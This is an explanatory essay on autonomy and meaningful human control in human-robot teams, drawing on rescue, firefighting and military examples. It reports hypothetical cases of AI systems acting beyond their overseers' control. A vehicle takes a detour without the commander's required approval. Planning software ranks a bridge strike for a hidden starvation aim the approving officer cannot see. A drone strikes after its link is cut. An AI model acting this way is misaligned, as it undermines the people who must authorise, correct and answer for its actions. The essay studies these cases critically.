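# Autonomy in human-robot teams: human control, human choice and team performance

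## What autonomy and control mean when people and robots work together

In a human-robot team, at least one person and at least one robot or software agent have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Such teams search disaster sites, fly reconnaissance and strike military targets. Many of the robots now choose some of their own actions, and researchers disagree about how this affects the people who work with them.

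A rescuer outside a collapsed apartment block might have four tracked robots in the rubble, each with a camera, a microphone and a heat sensor. The concrete blocks their radio link to her for seconds or minutes at a time. She and the robots need each other, because she cannot crawl into the gaps where people may be lying and the robots cannot judge whether a faint sound justifies the danger of cutting through a wall. She also cannot steer four machines by hand over a link that keeps failing, so somebody has to decide in advance what a robot may do when it cannot reach her.

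Machine autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions in changing conditions without a person directing each one. A robot that finds its planned stairwell gone and works out another way down has some of it. Human autonomy is a person's capacity to choose and act for her own reasons. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) groups philosophers' and psychologists' accounts of human autonomy under self-determination (inner control over one's choices) and independence (freedom from outside control). The rescuer might keep her independence, since nobody stops her from overruling a robot, and still lose some self-determination if she searches the east wing only because the software put it at the top of her screen.

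Robotics researchers mostly use "autonomy" to mean the machine's autonomy. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 articles on human-robot interaction. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant operation without a human operator. Eleven of the 500 dealt with human autonomy alone. A robot may gain autonomy without the person losing any. If it takes over the driving, for example, the rescuer could have more time to make real choices. Using one word for both kinds of autonomy makes it easy to assume a trade-off, which may exist in a particular team but needs evidence.

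### Automation and autonomy

Automation usually means a fixed response, in contrast to autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, give the example of a toaster that runs for a set time whatever bread is in it. A toaster that sensed how brown the bread was and stopped when it was done would be closer to autonomy. In the rubble, a robot that halts whenever its bumper touches something is automated, while a robot that compares three routes around the obstacle and takes the one least likely to bring down loose concrete is exercising autonomy.

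Researchers disagree about where this boundary lies. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, associate autonomy with self-governance, adaptation and learning, but they also point out that every machine runs an algorithm, so the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They describe a pilot who relies on an autopilot without worry but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone as wingman. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot is doing, but largely has to trust that the drone will provide support.

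*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) ties autonomy to authority instead, so a machine operates autonomously when it executes actions without human intervention. The two criteria can classify the same device differently. An airbag is autonomous by the authority criterion because it deploys without human intervention, but it is automation by the adaptation criterion because it only ever does one thing. For search robots, adaptation seems the more useful test, because a rescuer's difficulties begin when she can no longer predict what a robot will do next. The distinction isn't sharp, though, and a robot that picks from three stored routes falls somewhere in the middle.

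### The ten levels of 1978

The level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine decides, from none, through advice and consent, to acting without asking. The best-known scale comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists their ten levels in roughly this form:

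| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
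| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

At level 1, the rescuer drives one robot with a joystick while the other three sit still. At level 4, the software suggests a move, such as entering the stairwell on the left, and she can accept or reject it, but she still drives the robot. At level 5, she presses a button and the robot drives itself there. At level 7, the robot enters the stairwell and then informs her. She can call it back, but she can't prevent the first move, so her order would come too late if that move brought down a ceiling. At level 10, the robot searches according to its software and continues even if she orders it out.

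A poor radio link is a particular problem at level 6. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a search-and-rescue set-up where the person sees the site only through the robot's cameras. After each action, the interface beeps and gives the person ten seconds to respond. If no response comes, a robot with a planning capability executes the next step of its plan, so silence counts as permission. If the rescuer's link drops for thirty seconds, her silence doesn't reflect a judgement, and nobody can object to what the robot does during that time, whatever level of autonomy its manual states.

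### Why one number is too coarse

The rescuer could let a robot find its own path through the rubble and report afterwards (level 7), but still insist on approving any decision to classify a victim as dead (level 5). No single level describes this robot's autonomy. The average is 6, the veto level, but she has a veto on neither task. The online survey chapter *Autonomy* reports the same objection from the researchers Miller and Parasuraman, who thought such scales were most useful when applied to one subtask at a time and suspected that the older scales were averages over many tasks.

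Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a job more finely, into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Recent work goes further. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, extracted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and examined how requirements divide among functions the human leads, functions the robot leads and functions they share. *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (2026) keeps a six-level scale but rates the worker and the robot separately on planning, cognition, learning, physical ability and improvisation. At the lowest level, the robot cannot improvise and halts at every unexpected condition.

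There is also a difference between authority and ability. Sheridan's levels describe a relationship, as Goodrich and colleagues point out: who may start, stop or interrupt an action. How well the robot performs the action is a separate matter, and nothing prevents an agency from running a hopeless robot at level 10. Goodrich and colleagues propose to measure ability directly. Take every course of events that the algorithm of a robot *R* can produce within a time limit, from any starting state. This set is the robot's behaviour potential, *BP(R)*. The courses of events that pass through a goal state form its success potential, *SP(R)*. The ratio of the two is what they call fulfilment:

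Fulfilment = |*SP(R)*| / |*BP(R)*|

If a search robot has 40 equally weighted possible runs and 30 of them reach the assigned room in time, its fulfilment is 0.75, and it needs help in the other quarter. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner scores 1 because it always brings the room down to the set temperature, although it can do almost nothing else. A high score means that the robot rarely needs a person for its task, which may be trivial.

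Shneiderman objects to the scale because it runs in a single line from full human control to full automation, which implies that more automation always means less human control. He thinks this is often false, so he puts automation and human control on separate axes. Surgical robots can be high on both, since the automation lets surgeons make more precise incisions. A search robot that keeps its own balance on loose brick while the rescuer steers would be a similar case. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on human control, because there is no time for a person to step in. He quotes the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which in 2012 called the levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

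These are good objections to using the scale to measure a whole robot. They are much weaker when the scale is applied to a single decision, such as who approves entry to this stairwell. The ten levels can still be used to describe fairly clearly who can do what, and when, in that decision.

Shneiderman also dislikes the word "team". He thinks computers are not teammates and should simply support what people do. Lyons and colleagues think that people who depend closely on a machine can come to treat it as a teammate, and that this may make joint work run more smoothly. A definition that requires only distinct roles and mutual dependence does not settle this disagreement.

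### The supervisor's job

For most of the day, the rescuer exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring the machines that do the work, and stepping in when needed. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator. The usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which make up most of the conditions in a collapsed building.

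Variable autonomy is a design in which the level of autonomy can change during a mission, at the request of the person, the machine or both. The rescuer might approve every move near a suspected survivor but let the robots roam freely on floors she believes are empty. Mixed initiative is a form of variable autonomy in which both the person and the machine can take or give up control. For example, a robot with its track caught in wire could hand control to the rescuer without being asked, and take it back if the radio failed.

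Military and legal writers more often describe control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine needs approval to act. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene. The rescuer is in the loop at level 5, on it at level 6 and out of it at level 10. If the signal is lost, she can also go from on the loop to out of it without anyone choosing the change.

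Whether she can use her authority depends on what she knows. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. She has it if she knows that the third robot has stopped, that it stopped because the floor is sagging, and that it will back out the way it came. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. She shows automation bias if she sends the robot on because the software marks a room as empty, even though the microphone has picked up tapping.

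Lyons and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. A rescuer whose trust is calibrated would rely less on a robot's heat sensor when the robot moved from an area of cold concrete, where the sensor works well, to one beside a burst hot-water pipe.

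### Three questions and the evidence for them

People often mix up three questions about human-robot teams. The first is whether a person can keep real control of the robots, or only control in name. The second is whether the people keep their own freedom of choice. The third is whether the team does its job better or worse as the robots make more of the decisions.

The answers can differ. Suppose the rescuer moves all four robots from level 5 to level 7. They cover the building faster and find two more people alive, because they no longer wait for her through every radio gap. But she now reads reports of things that have already happened, and can no longer explain why one robot skipped the laundry room. She can also lose choice while people keep control. If her commander orders her to follow the software's search order exactly, people still command the robots and can stop them at any moment,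 but she has very little left to choose. If she goes back to level 1, she regains both control and choice, but three robots stand idle while trapped people wait.

Conceptual arguments and formal models can help answer these questions by exposing a confusion, such as the use of one number for several tasks, or by showing that a design cannot work as its makers intend, but they cannot be used to measure how often a tired supervisor misses a warning. Researchers measure that in laboratory experiments, where they can change the level of autonomy, hold the rest steady and attribute the difference in results to the change. The dynamic control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is an early example. These experiments are limited by their lack of realism. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that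 the field should move from constrained artificial situations towards real operating environments, partly because models of automation levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

Field trials expose teams to mud, dust and failing radios, but they usually involve few teams and many things vary at once, so it is harder to tell what caused a result. Wars and disasters involve real stakes and real errors, but they rarely allow a comparison with what would have happened under another arrangement, and the records often belong to organisations with an interest in how the events are judged. Surveys of soldiers and rescuers, and published government policies, show what people want, will accept or intend to forbid. A ministry's rule that a human must approve every strike is good evidence of its policy, but doesn't show that the human would notice a wrong target.

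## What would make human control meaningful

Suppose an officer must approve every strike, and her software shows her a new target every twenty seconds with a photograph and a confidence score. She is in the loop, but twenty seconds isn't long enough to find out whether the militia that used a building last year is still there, and she has no other source of information. She will probably approve nearly everything. If she refuses a target, the same building may appear on another officer's screen an hour later.

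An officer may have a button to press in an autonomous weapon system but lack time, information, an understanding of how the software picks targets, and the power to change the outcome. Campaigners and military analysts brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons to ask for more control than this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can influence one part of a system but not the parts that matter more morally. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting this officer of a war crime might be unfair, and a prosecutor might struggle to get the conviction.

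*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons probably imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 not to alert his superiors when a computer reported an American missile launch. He believed, correctly, that the report was false. Petrov had his own view of whether the report was plausible, and his decision changed what happened next. The officer with twenty seconds has the same formal role but neither of these advantages.

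Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews that found four elements common to existing definitions. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The system must behave predictably and reliably under extensive testing. Someone must be accountable for it from design to decommissioning. The officer's button provides little of this beyond a way to intervene.

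### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will for a theory behind such lists. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. The process that led her to act must respond to reasons, so that she would have acted differently given a strong reason to. It must also be her own, which rules out brainwashing, for example. A man with agoraphobia who sees someone in danger in the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. He has an excuse because his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts.

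Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into requirements for its design. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Consider a targeting system that reports whether children are present. It tracks the presence of children if both of these statements are true:

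- If no children were present, the system would not report any.
- If children were present, the system would report them.

A system can give the right answer on every test and still fail. In one well-known example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking requires a system to act on people's reasons as well as get the facts right. If the commander's reason for an attack disappeared, for example, the attack should stop.

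The reasons in this condition can be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the operator's. A system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. People who agree on the condition can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a particular system meets it.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) summarises the condition as requiring this person to have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system's actions, capabilities and possible effects. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink when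 he knew he would drive.

Tracing becomes harder when several people and a machine are involved. Aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that take over in split-second emergencies, although the pilot can override them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a later collision. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, that person may be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make the pilot's check possible.

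### A drone that loses its link

Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area until they strike a target. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports of Ukrainian forces using some that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. Imagine that an operator watches video from such a drone, picks out a truck loaded with ammunition and approves the attack. Thirty seconds before impact, jamming cuts the link. The drone tracks the truck by image recognition and flies on. While the operator's screen is blank, an ambulance pulls up beside the truck.

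Whether the drone meets the tracking condition depends on how it would respond to the ambulance. If it breaks off whenever another vehicle comes close to the target, its behaviour still responds to a reason the operator would have had for holding fire. If it only matches the outline of the truck, it will attack whether or not the ambulance is there, so it fails the condition. It fails even if no ambulance comes and the strike goes perfectly, because the condition concerns what the drone would have done if one had come.

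So losing the link does not by itself end human control. An operator with a working link may still lack control if they see only a warm smudge on a thermal image, because they would miss the ambulance too.

Tracing depends on who knew that the drone would continue without a link. If the operator knew this when she approved the attack, or if her commander chose the setting after a proper briefing, the strike can be traced to that person. But the manufacturer might have changed the default from "turn back" to "continue" in a software update without telling the unit. The engineer who understood the code would then not know that the unit flew near a hospital road, and the commander who knew about the road would not know the code. Together they would have all the necessary knowledge, but neither would have both the technical and the moral understanding that tracing requires in at least one person.

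The conditions seem more useful for finding faults of this kind than for certifying a weapon as acceptable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond to the relevant facts with reasonable reliability, and they leave the threshold to be set for each purpose. A drone that reacts to vehicles might not react to a driver who climbs out with his hands up. The theory doesn't specify how many such cases the drone must handle to track human reasons well enough, which is a moral and political decision.

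The word "reasons" is also ambiguous, a problem that *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) set out to resolve. As Verhagen and colleagues describe it, a reason can be a state of mind that motivates someone or a fact that counts for or against an action. The two differ in the case of the drone. The operator wants to destroy the truck and doesn't know about the ambulance, so a drone that followed her state of mind would carry on, while one that responded to the facts would turn away. But the presence of the ambulance is a fact for everyone, so a drone that responds to it doesn't single out anyone as responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that tracing alone should determine responsibility. This seems right for blame, but tracking would still matter to an army that wanted to know, before buying the drone, whether it would turn away from an ambulance.

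### Four properties for designers

The requirement to "respond to human reasons" is hard for an engineer to implement. Cavalcante Siebert and co-authors tried to make the conditions usable by listing four properties that a human-robot team should have. Verhagen and colleagues summarise these properties.

The team needs an explicit moral operational design domain, which states the conditions, norms and values within which the robot may operate, and technical limits that keep the robot within it. People and robots need compatible representations of each other's tasks, roles, capabilities and limitations. The relevant people need the ability and the authority to change the robot's goals and correct what it does. The robot's actions must also be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

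For the drone, the domain might be limited to open country with no medical facility within two kilometres, and to no more than ten seconds of flight without a link. The compatible representations would include the operator's knowledge that the drone cannot recognise an ambulance. The operator would have to retain the authority to correct the drone during jamming, or the drone would have to abort when jamming started. A briefing record might show who accepted the remaining risk.

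A naval gun system already in use, Goalkeeper, comes close to having the first property. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes how it can fire autonomously at incoming missiles. Crews use this mode only in open water and against fast missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They make most of the moral judgement when they choose where to use it. A designer would need to anticipate far more on a street.

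### People decide and machines carry out

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO define meaningful human control more strictly. They require people to make all the moral decisions. A machine may carry out a moral decision a person has already made, but it may not influence the decision on its own initiative. People must also be able to do their task, with enough time, information and situation awareness. By this standard, the officer with twenty seconds per target doesn't have meaningful control, even though she formally makes every decision.

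Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, in which people make the moral decision beforehand, from realtime control, in which they make it as the problem arises. They list three reasons for using autonomous machines in war: links fail or the enemy jams them, some events are too fast for a person, and there may be too many robots for the available operators. In all these cases nobody can decide at the moment of action, so people have to make the moral decision beforehand. This gives them time to think, but they know less about the situation than they would under realtime control, when they often have too little time. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for late adjustments.

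It is then important to tell when a machine is merely carrying out a person's decision. A guided torpedo that hits the ship a crew fired it at seems a clear case. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship is less clear, since nobody has chosen the particular ship. An unmanned vessel that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat seems to interpret the order itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that these cases lie on a spectrum with no definable boundary, and that experts would have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

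Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including privacy, safety and freedom as well as life. They give locomotion as an example of a task that isn't morally sensitive. But when four robots search a collapsed building, the route each one takes affects which victims it reaches first, so on a literal reading of the definition the robots could hardly move without making moral decisions. They presumably intend a narrower definition, but they don't say which decisions it would exclude.

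Making the moral decision in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. One of their examples is a surveillance drone whose operator forbids it, before the flight, to fly low over civilians. During the flight the drone only has to obey, but to do that it has to recognise civilians. If it mistakes a group of farm workers for soldiers, it will do what the operator wanted to prevent. The operator's moral decision therefore protects civilians only if the drone also succeeds at the technical task of recognising them.

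Facts and values are just as hard to separate when a person makes the final choice. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell an American colonel's account of a situation in Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters shoot from the roof of a small apartment building and the soldiers below don't know whether families are inside. The soldiers can shell or bomb the building, approach it on foot or withdraw. Suppose a machine now estimates a 90 per cent probability that the building is empty. The soldiers still make the choice, but the estimate will nearly determine it. An engineer who decided that 90 per cent was enough to display the word "empty" has also made part of the decision, perhaps without realising it.

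People can probably separate moral from technical decisions when they can describe the target and the surroundings narrowly in advance, as with the torpedo or Goalkeeper. The separation looks much more doubtful in towns and rubble.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues think armed forces should ask for "meaningful human command" instead of meaningful human control. They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, for soldiers as well as machines. If a commander directs every step of a patrol, the patrol leader has almost no autonomy. Many Western armies therefore profess mission command, a philosophy that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose.

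They propose to treat robots in much the same way. This has advantages in war, because a robot that needs constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a person also loses the speed that made the robot useful. The diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations have also moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

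They illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, air evacuation is too dangerous, and the commander sends him to a field hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast exposed route, a slow hidden one and a compromise, and the commander picks the compromise. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle messages the commander. The message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves.

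Hepworth and colleagues see this as the disciplined initiative a commander would hope for from a good soldier. It could also be a gap in the orders. The commander never said what to do if the vehicle couldn't reach him, and the software filled the gap in a way he happened to like. A human driver might well have made the same choice. Unlike the software, she could have explained afterwards what she thought he wanted, and she would have known without being told that the point of concealment was to keep the wounded man alive. If she had gone badly wrong, a court martial could have held her responsible.

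Researchers disagree about whether a machine can understand intent in this sense. In 2020, Bunker assessed how far the principles of mission command apply to machines. His answer was "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues keep the "no" for trust but change the other four answers to "yes". They qualify two of these, with "functional confidence" for understanding and "functionally bounded" for initiative. Their main evidence is the story, which they wrote themselves. The confidence is also the commander's, and it doesn't show that the vehicle understands anything. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

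In one example, a supply vehicle follows a platoon sergeant everywhere, and the soldiers start to think of him as its favourite person. It follows him because a quirk in its algorithm gives too much weight to familiar data when selecting a beacon to follow. Nothing goes wrong in this case, but soldiers who believed the vehicle was loyal would make bad predictions about what it would do if the sergeant were hit.

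Hepworth and colleagues have a stronger argument about responsibility. They say that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so commanders remain accountable whatever the machine does. But a vehicle can't share responsibility as a human subordinate does, so the commander bears all of it. For that to be fair, he would need to know how the vehicle turns his words into limits and priorities, and tracing requires the same knowledge. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues recommend, such as tested limits and clear rules for when the machine must report back, is sensible but hard to distinguish from prior control.

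### Approving a plan nobody can explain

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz raised a more basic objection in an April 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review. The Italian edition published it as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull'IA è un'illusione* (Maoz, 2026), or roughly, "Why it is an illusion to think people can intervene in a war based on AI". Maoz argues that people don't fully understand how AI systems work, so an approver may not know what a system is trying to do. He calls this an "intention gap" and considers the debate about humans in the loop a comforting distraction from it.

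Suppose that planning software recommends destroying a bridge. The officer's screen correctly shows that an enemy convoy will cross it tonight and that the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success. But the software ranked the bridge first because destroying it would also cut off food to a town, which it calculated would make the enemy more likely to surrender. The officer approves the strike without knowing that it is part of a plan to starve the town, which she would have rejected. More time with the same screen would not have helped her, because it didn't show why the software chose the bridge.

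A reply to Maoz is titled *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, and that approach has much in its favor. Commanders can't read their soldiers' minds either, so they rely on training, exercises and past conduct. Tracking requires that the machine would behave differently if the relevant facts or reasons were different. Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time, without a theory of what the machine intends. If they removed the town from the data and the bridge fell to ninth place on the list, they could tell the officer that the town had raised the bridge's ranking.

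But they would have to think of removing the town. The wolf classifier passed every test that didn't include a husky in the snow. Behavioural tests therefore meet Maoz's objection only for situations that resemble the tested ones, and many situations in war don't. His objection is most convincing for open-ended planning software, and much less so for a machine with a narrow job that people have tested where they will use it.

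If the officer's approval leads to a disaster, the record will show that she pressed the button. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply the term to an autonomous car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on the motorway. The driver has too little time and awareness of the traffic to do anything useful, so he is blamed for a design fault even though he was never really in control.

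An organisation could produce a moral crumple zone by applying the tracing condition carelessly. It could name an operator for each robot, have her sign a form accepting responsibility, and claim that every action traces back to a person. But signing a form doesn't give her the understanding that tracing requires. If the system made her task impossible, responsibility should rest with the people who designed or bought it.

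### Measuring it

If armies and fire services require meaningful human control, they need a way to tell whether they have it. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking people how much control they felt they had, measuring whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and asking them afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate. They tried part of this with eight soldiers, who worked with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot in a virtual-reality mission set after an explosion in a block of flats. Participants said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Some also said control was important but shouldn't mean approving many of the robot's activities.

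Verhagen and colleagues looked for more objective measures, using firefighting as their case. Rotterdam's fire department already sends robots into buildings too dangerous for people. Firefighters mostly steer such robots by hand. Verhagen and colleagues envisage a robot that would work on its own, recognise morally sensitive situations and pass them to the operator, who could also step in at any time. One such situation is a choice between the safety of firefighters and the life of a victim.

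The danger is that the robot fails to recognise such a situation and decides for itself. If the operator steps in, this is a hit, and if she doesn't, it is a miss. If she steps in when the situation wasn't morally sensitive, it is a false alarm. Two rates follow:

Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

True discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

If the robot wrongly keeps ten moral decisions for itself and the operator catches eight of them, her hit rate is 0.8. If she also interrupts it twelve times unnecessarily, her true discovery rate is 8/20, or 0.4.

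Verhagen and colleagues put six deliberately provocative statements about measurement to five experts in an online discussion of about 90 minutes. Two of those who discussed these rates thought that the hit rate mattered for meaningful human control and the true discovery rate did not, because an unnecessary intervention still leaves a person in charge. That seems too tolerant of unnecessary interventions. An operator who constantly interrupted the robot would have a perfect hit rate, but she would again be steering it by hand, with the kind of workload that some soldiers in the virtual-reality mission didn't want.

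All five experts thought that misses caused by overload indicated a lack of meaningful control. Before judging how much control an operator had, they also wanted to know why she had been unaware that a situation was morally sensitive. One expert pointed out that a single good or bad outcome is weak evidence of how much control a person had, because someone in full control can still make a mistake.

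For tracing, the experts discussed an existing method called the cascade approach, which scores four aspects on a six-point scale. Verhagen and colleagues propose a version in which each step can only keep or lower the score from the step before:

*C*₁ = the higher of the human's and the robot's operational control

*C*₂ = min(*C*₁, the operator's involvement)

*C*₃ = min(*C*₂, her understanding of the robot, her ability to interact with it)

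*C*₄ = min(*C*₃, her understanding of her moral responsibility)

The researchers would measure the operator's involvement and understanding by pausing a simulation at random moments and asking her what is happening and what the robot is doing. They would use her hit and true discovery rates to assess how well she can interact with the robot. They would interview her about moral responsibility and the reasons for her misses, and check whether outcomes complied with firefighting guidelines.

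In one example, an overloaded operator scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. The final scores suggest that the overloaded operator is worse off. But her only problem may be that the robot sends her too many messages, which a designer could fix, while the inexperienced operator may be weak in three areas. The experts preferred to look at all the scores because a single final score loses this information. They also rejected a pass mark, because the scores are subjective and they thought the goal should be the highest possible score.

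Another problem with the hit rate is that someone must first establish which situations are morally sensitive. Verhagen and colleagues planned to ask people to rate situations on a seven-point scale, build a statistical model from features such as the number of victims and the risk of collapse, and have the robot hand over to a human when the predicted rating passed a threshold. That would give researchers a usable standard, but one based on average opinion, so a situation that few people recognised as sensitive would count as technical.

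A discussion among five experts can produce ideas for measures and expose some bad ones, but it can't show that the measures work. The group consisted of an engineer, a lawyer, a human-factors specialist and two computer scientists. All five had published on meaningful human control, and four had written about how to put it into practice, so they were unlikely to doubt that the project made sense. They responded to statements the researchers had written, and one person coded the transcript. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that they held only one session, and defend this as appropriate for such a specialised subject. None of the experts supervised a robot during the study, so the study provides no evidence about how many of a robot's mistakes a firefighter would catch.

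## Whether handing decisions to a machine costs a person their own autonomy

A rescuer who searches the east wing first only because the software put it at the top of her screen still controls her robots, but she may have lost some of her own autonomy. A person can also give up control without any obvious loss of autonomy. For example, a fire officer at a burning warehouse might have his own reason for leaving the whole search to his robots, such as needing to question a foreman who knows where the night shift sleeps.

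Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, divides a person's autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that her values and beliefs are her own and don't come from manipulation. Agency means that she can make and carry out decisions about important aspects of her life, which requires some freedom and meaningful options. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, also stresses skills and attitudes, such as being able to reflect critically on one's values and trusting oneself to do what one sets out to do.

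Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own. Suppose that after ten years with the software, an officer sincerely believes that good officers never second-guess it. Under procedural theories, whether this belief is her own depends on how she came to hold it. In one version, it is her own if she would keep it after learning what had influenced her. Critics point out that an oppressive upbringing can lead people to endorse their own subordination. Under substantive theories, the content of the belief also matters, and anyone who values her own subservience might not count as autonomous. Critics of these theories ask who decides which values are the right ones. The dispute matters for armies and fire services because they train people to defer.

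### Delegation as a choice

Prunkl argues that delegating a task doesn't in itself reduce a person's autonomy. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. John now decides what to buy, but nobody forced Sarah to ask him or to eat what he bought. Prunkl concludes that Sarah has kept her autonomy, as long as she delegated voluntarily and with informed consent. She thinks this applies almost unchanged to delegating tasks to AI systems. She also mentions a similar proposal by Floridi and Cowls, who add that people should be able to take the decision back.

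Sarah easily meets all three conditions. A drone operator may not meet any of them.

His commander may have ordered him to use the targeting software. A fire officer may have no such order, but if her department has bought robots in place of two firefighters, she can't search the building without the robots. Prunkl considers a similar difficulty, in which Sarah really has no time and no choice but to ask John. Prunkl replies that people already depend on electricity and on each other, so if autonomy required independence, hardly anyone would have it. She requires instead that the dependence be legitimate and morally defensible. This seems right, but she gives no test of legitimacy beyond asking how a system affects the freedoms and opportunities that a society considers fundamental.

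To give informed consent, the operator would need to know what the software decides, what it ignores and when it tends to go wrong. He doesn't need to understand the code, just as Sarah doesn't need to understand John's brain. She needs to know roughly what he will buy and whether he remembers that she is allergic to nuts. An operator who knows only that the software gives each vehicle a score has consented to something he can't describe.

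Sarah can also take the decision back by phoning John in the shop, or do her own shopping next week. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, reports that several weapon systems then in use gave the operator only a fraction of a second to veto an action. The fire officer may have a minute, but if the robot is two floors up in thick smoke, she would have to steer it without knowing what is around it. Her department can reverse the delegation by cancelling the contract next year, but that doesn't help her tonight. Prunkl notes that Floridi and Cowls leave it unclear whether the "humans" who should be able to reverse a delegation are operators, users or citizens, and that the answer would radically change what designers and governments have to do.

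The biggest difference from Sarah's case is that someone other than the operator usually decides to delegate, such as a ministry or fire chief who has software choose the targets or the search order. It is as if Sarah's employer had sent John to do her shopping and told her to cook whatever he brought home. Prunkl's argument shows that the ministry keeps its freedom of choice when it delegates, but it doesn't show the same for the operator.

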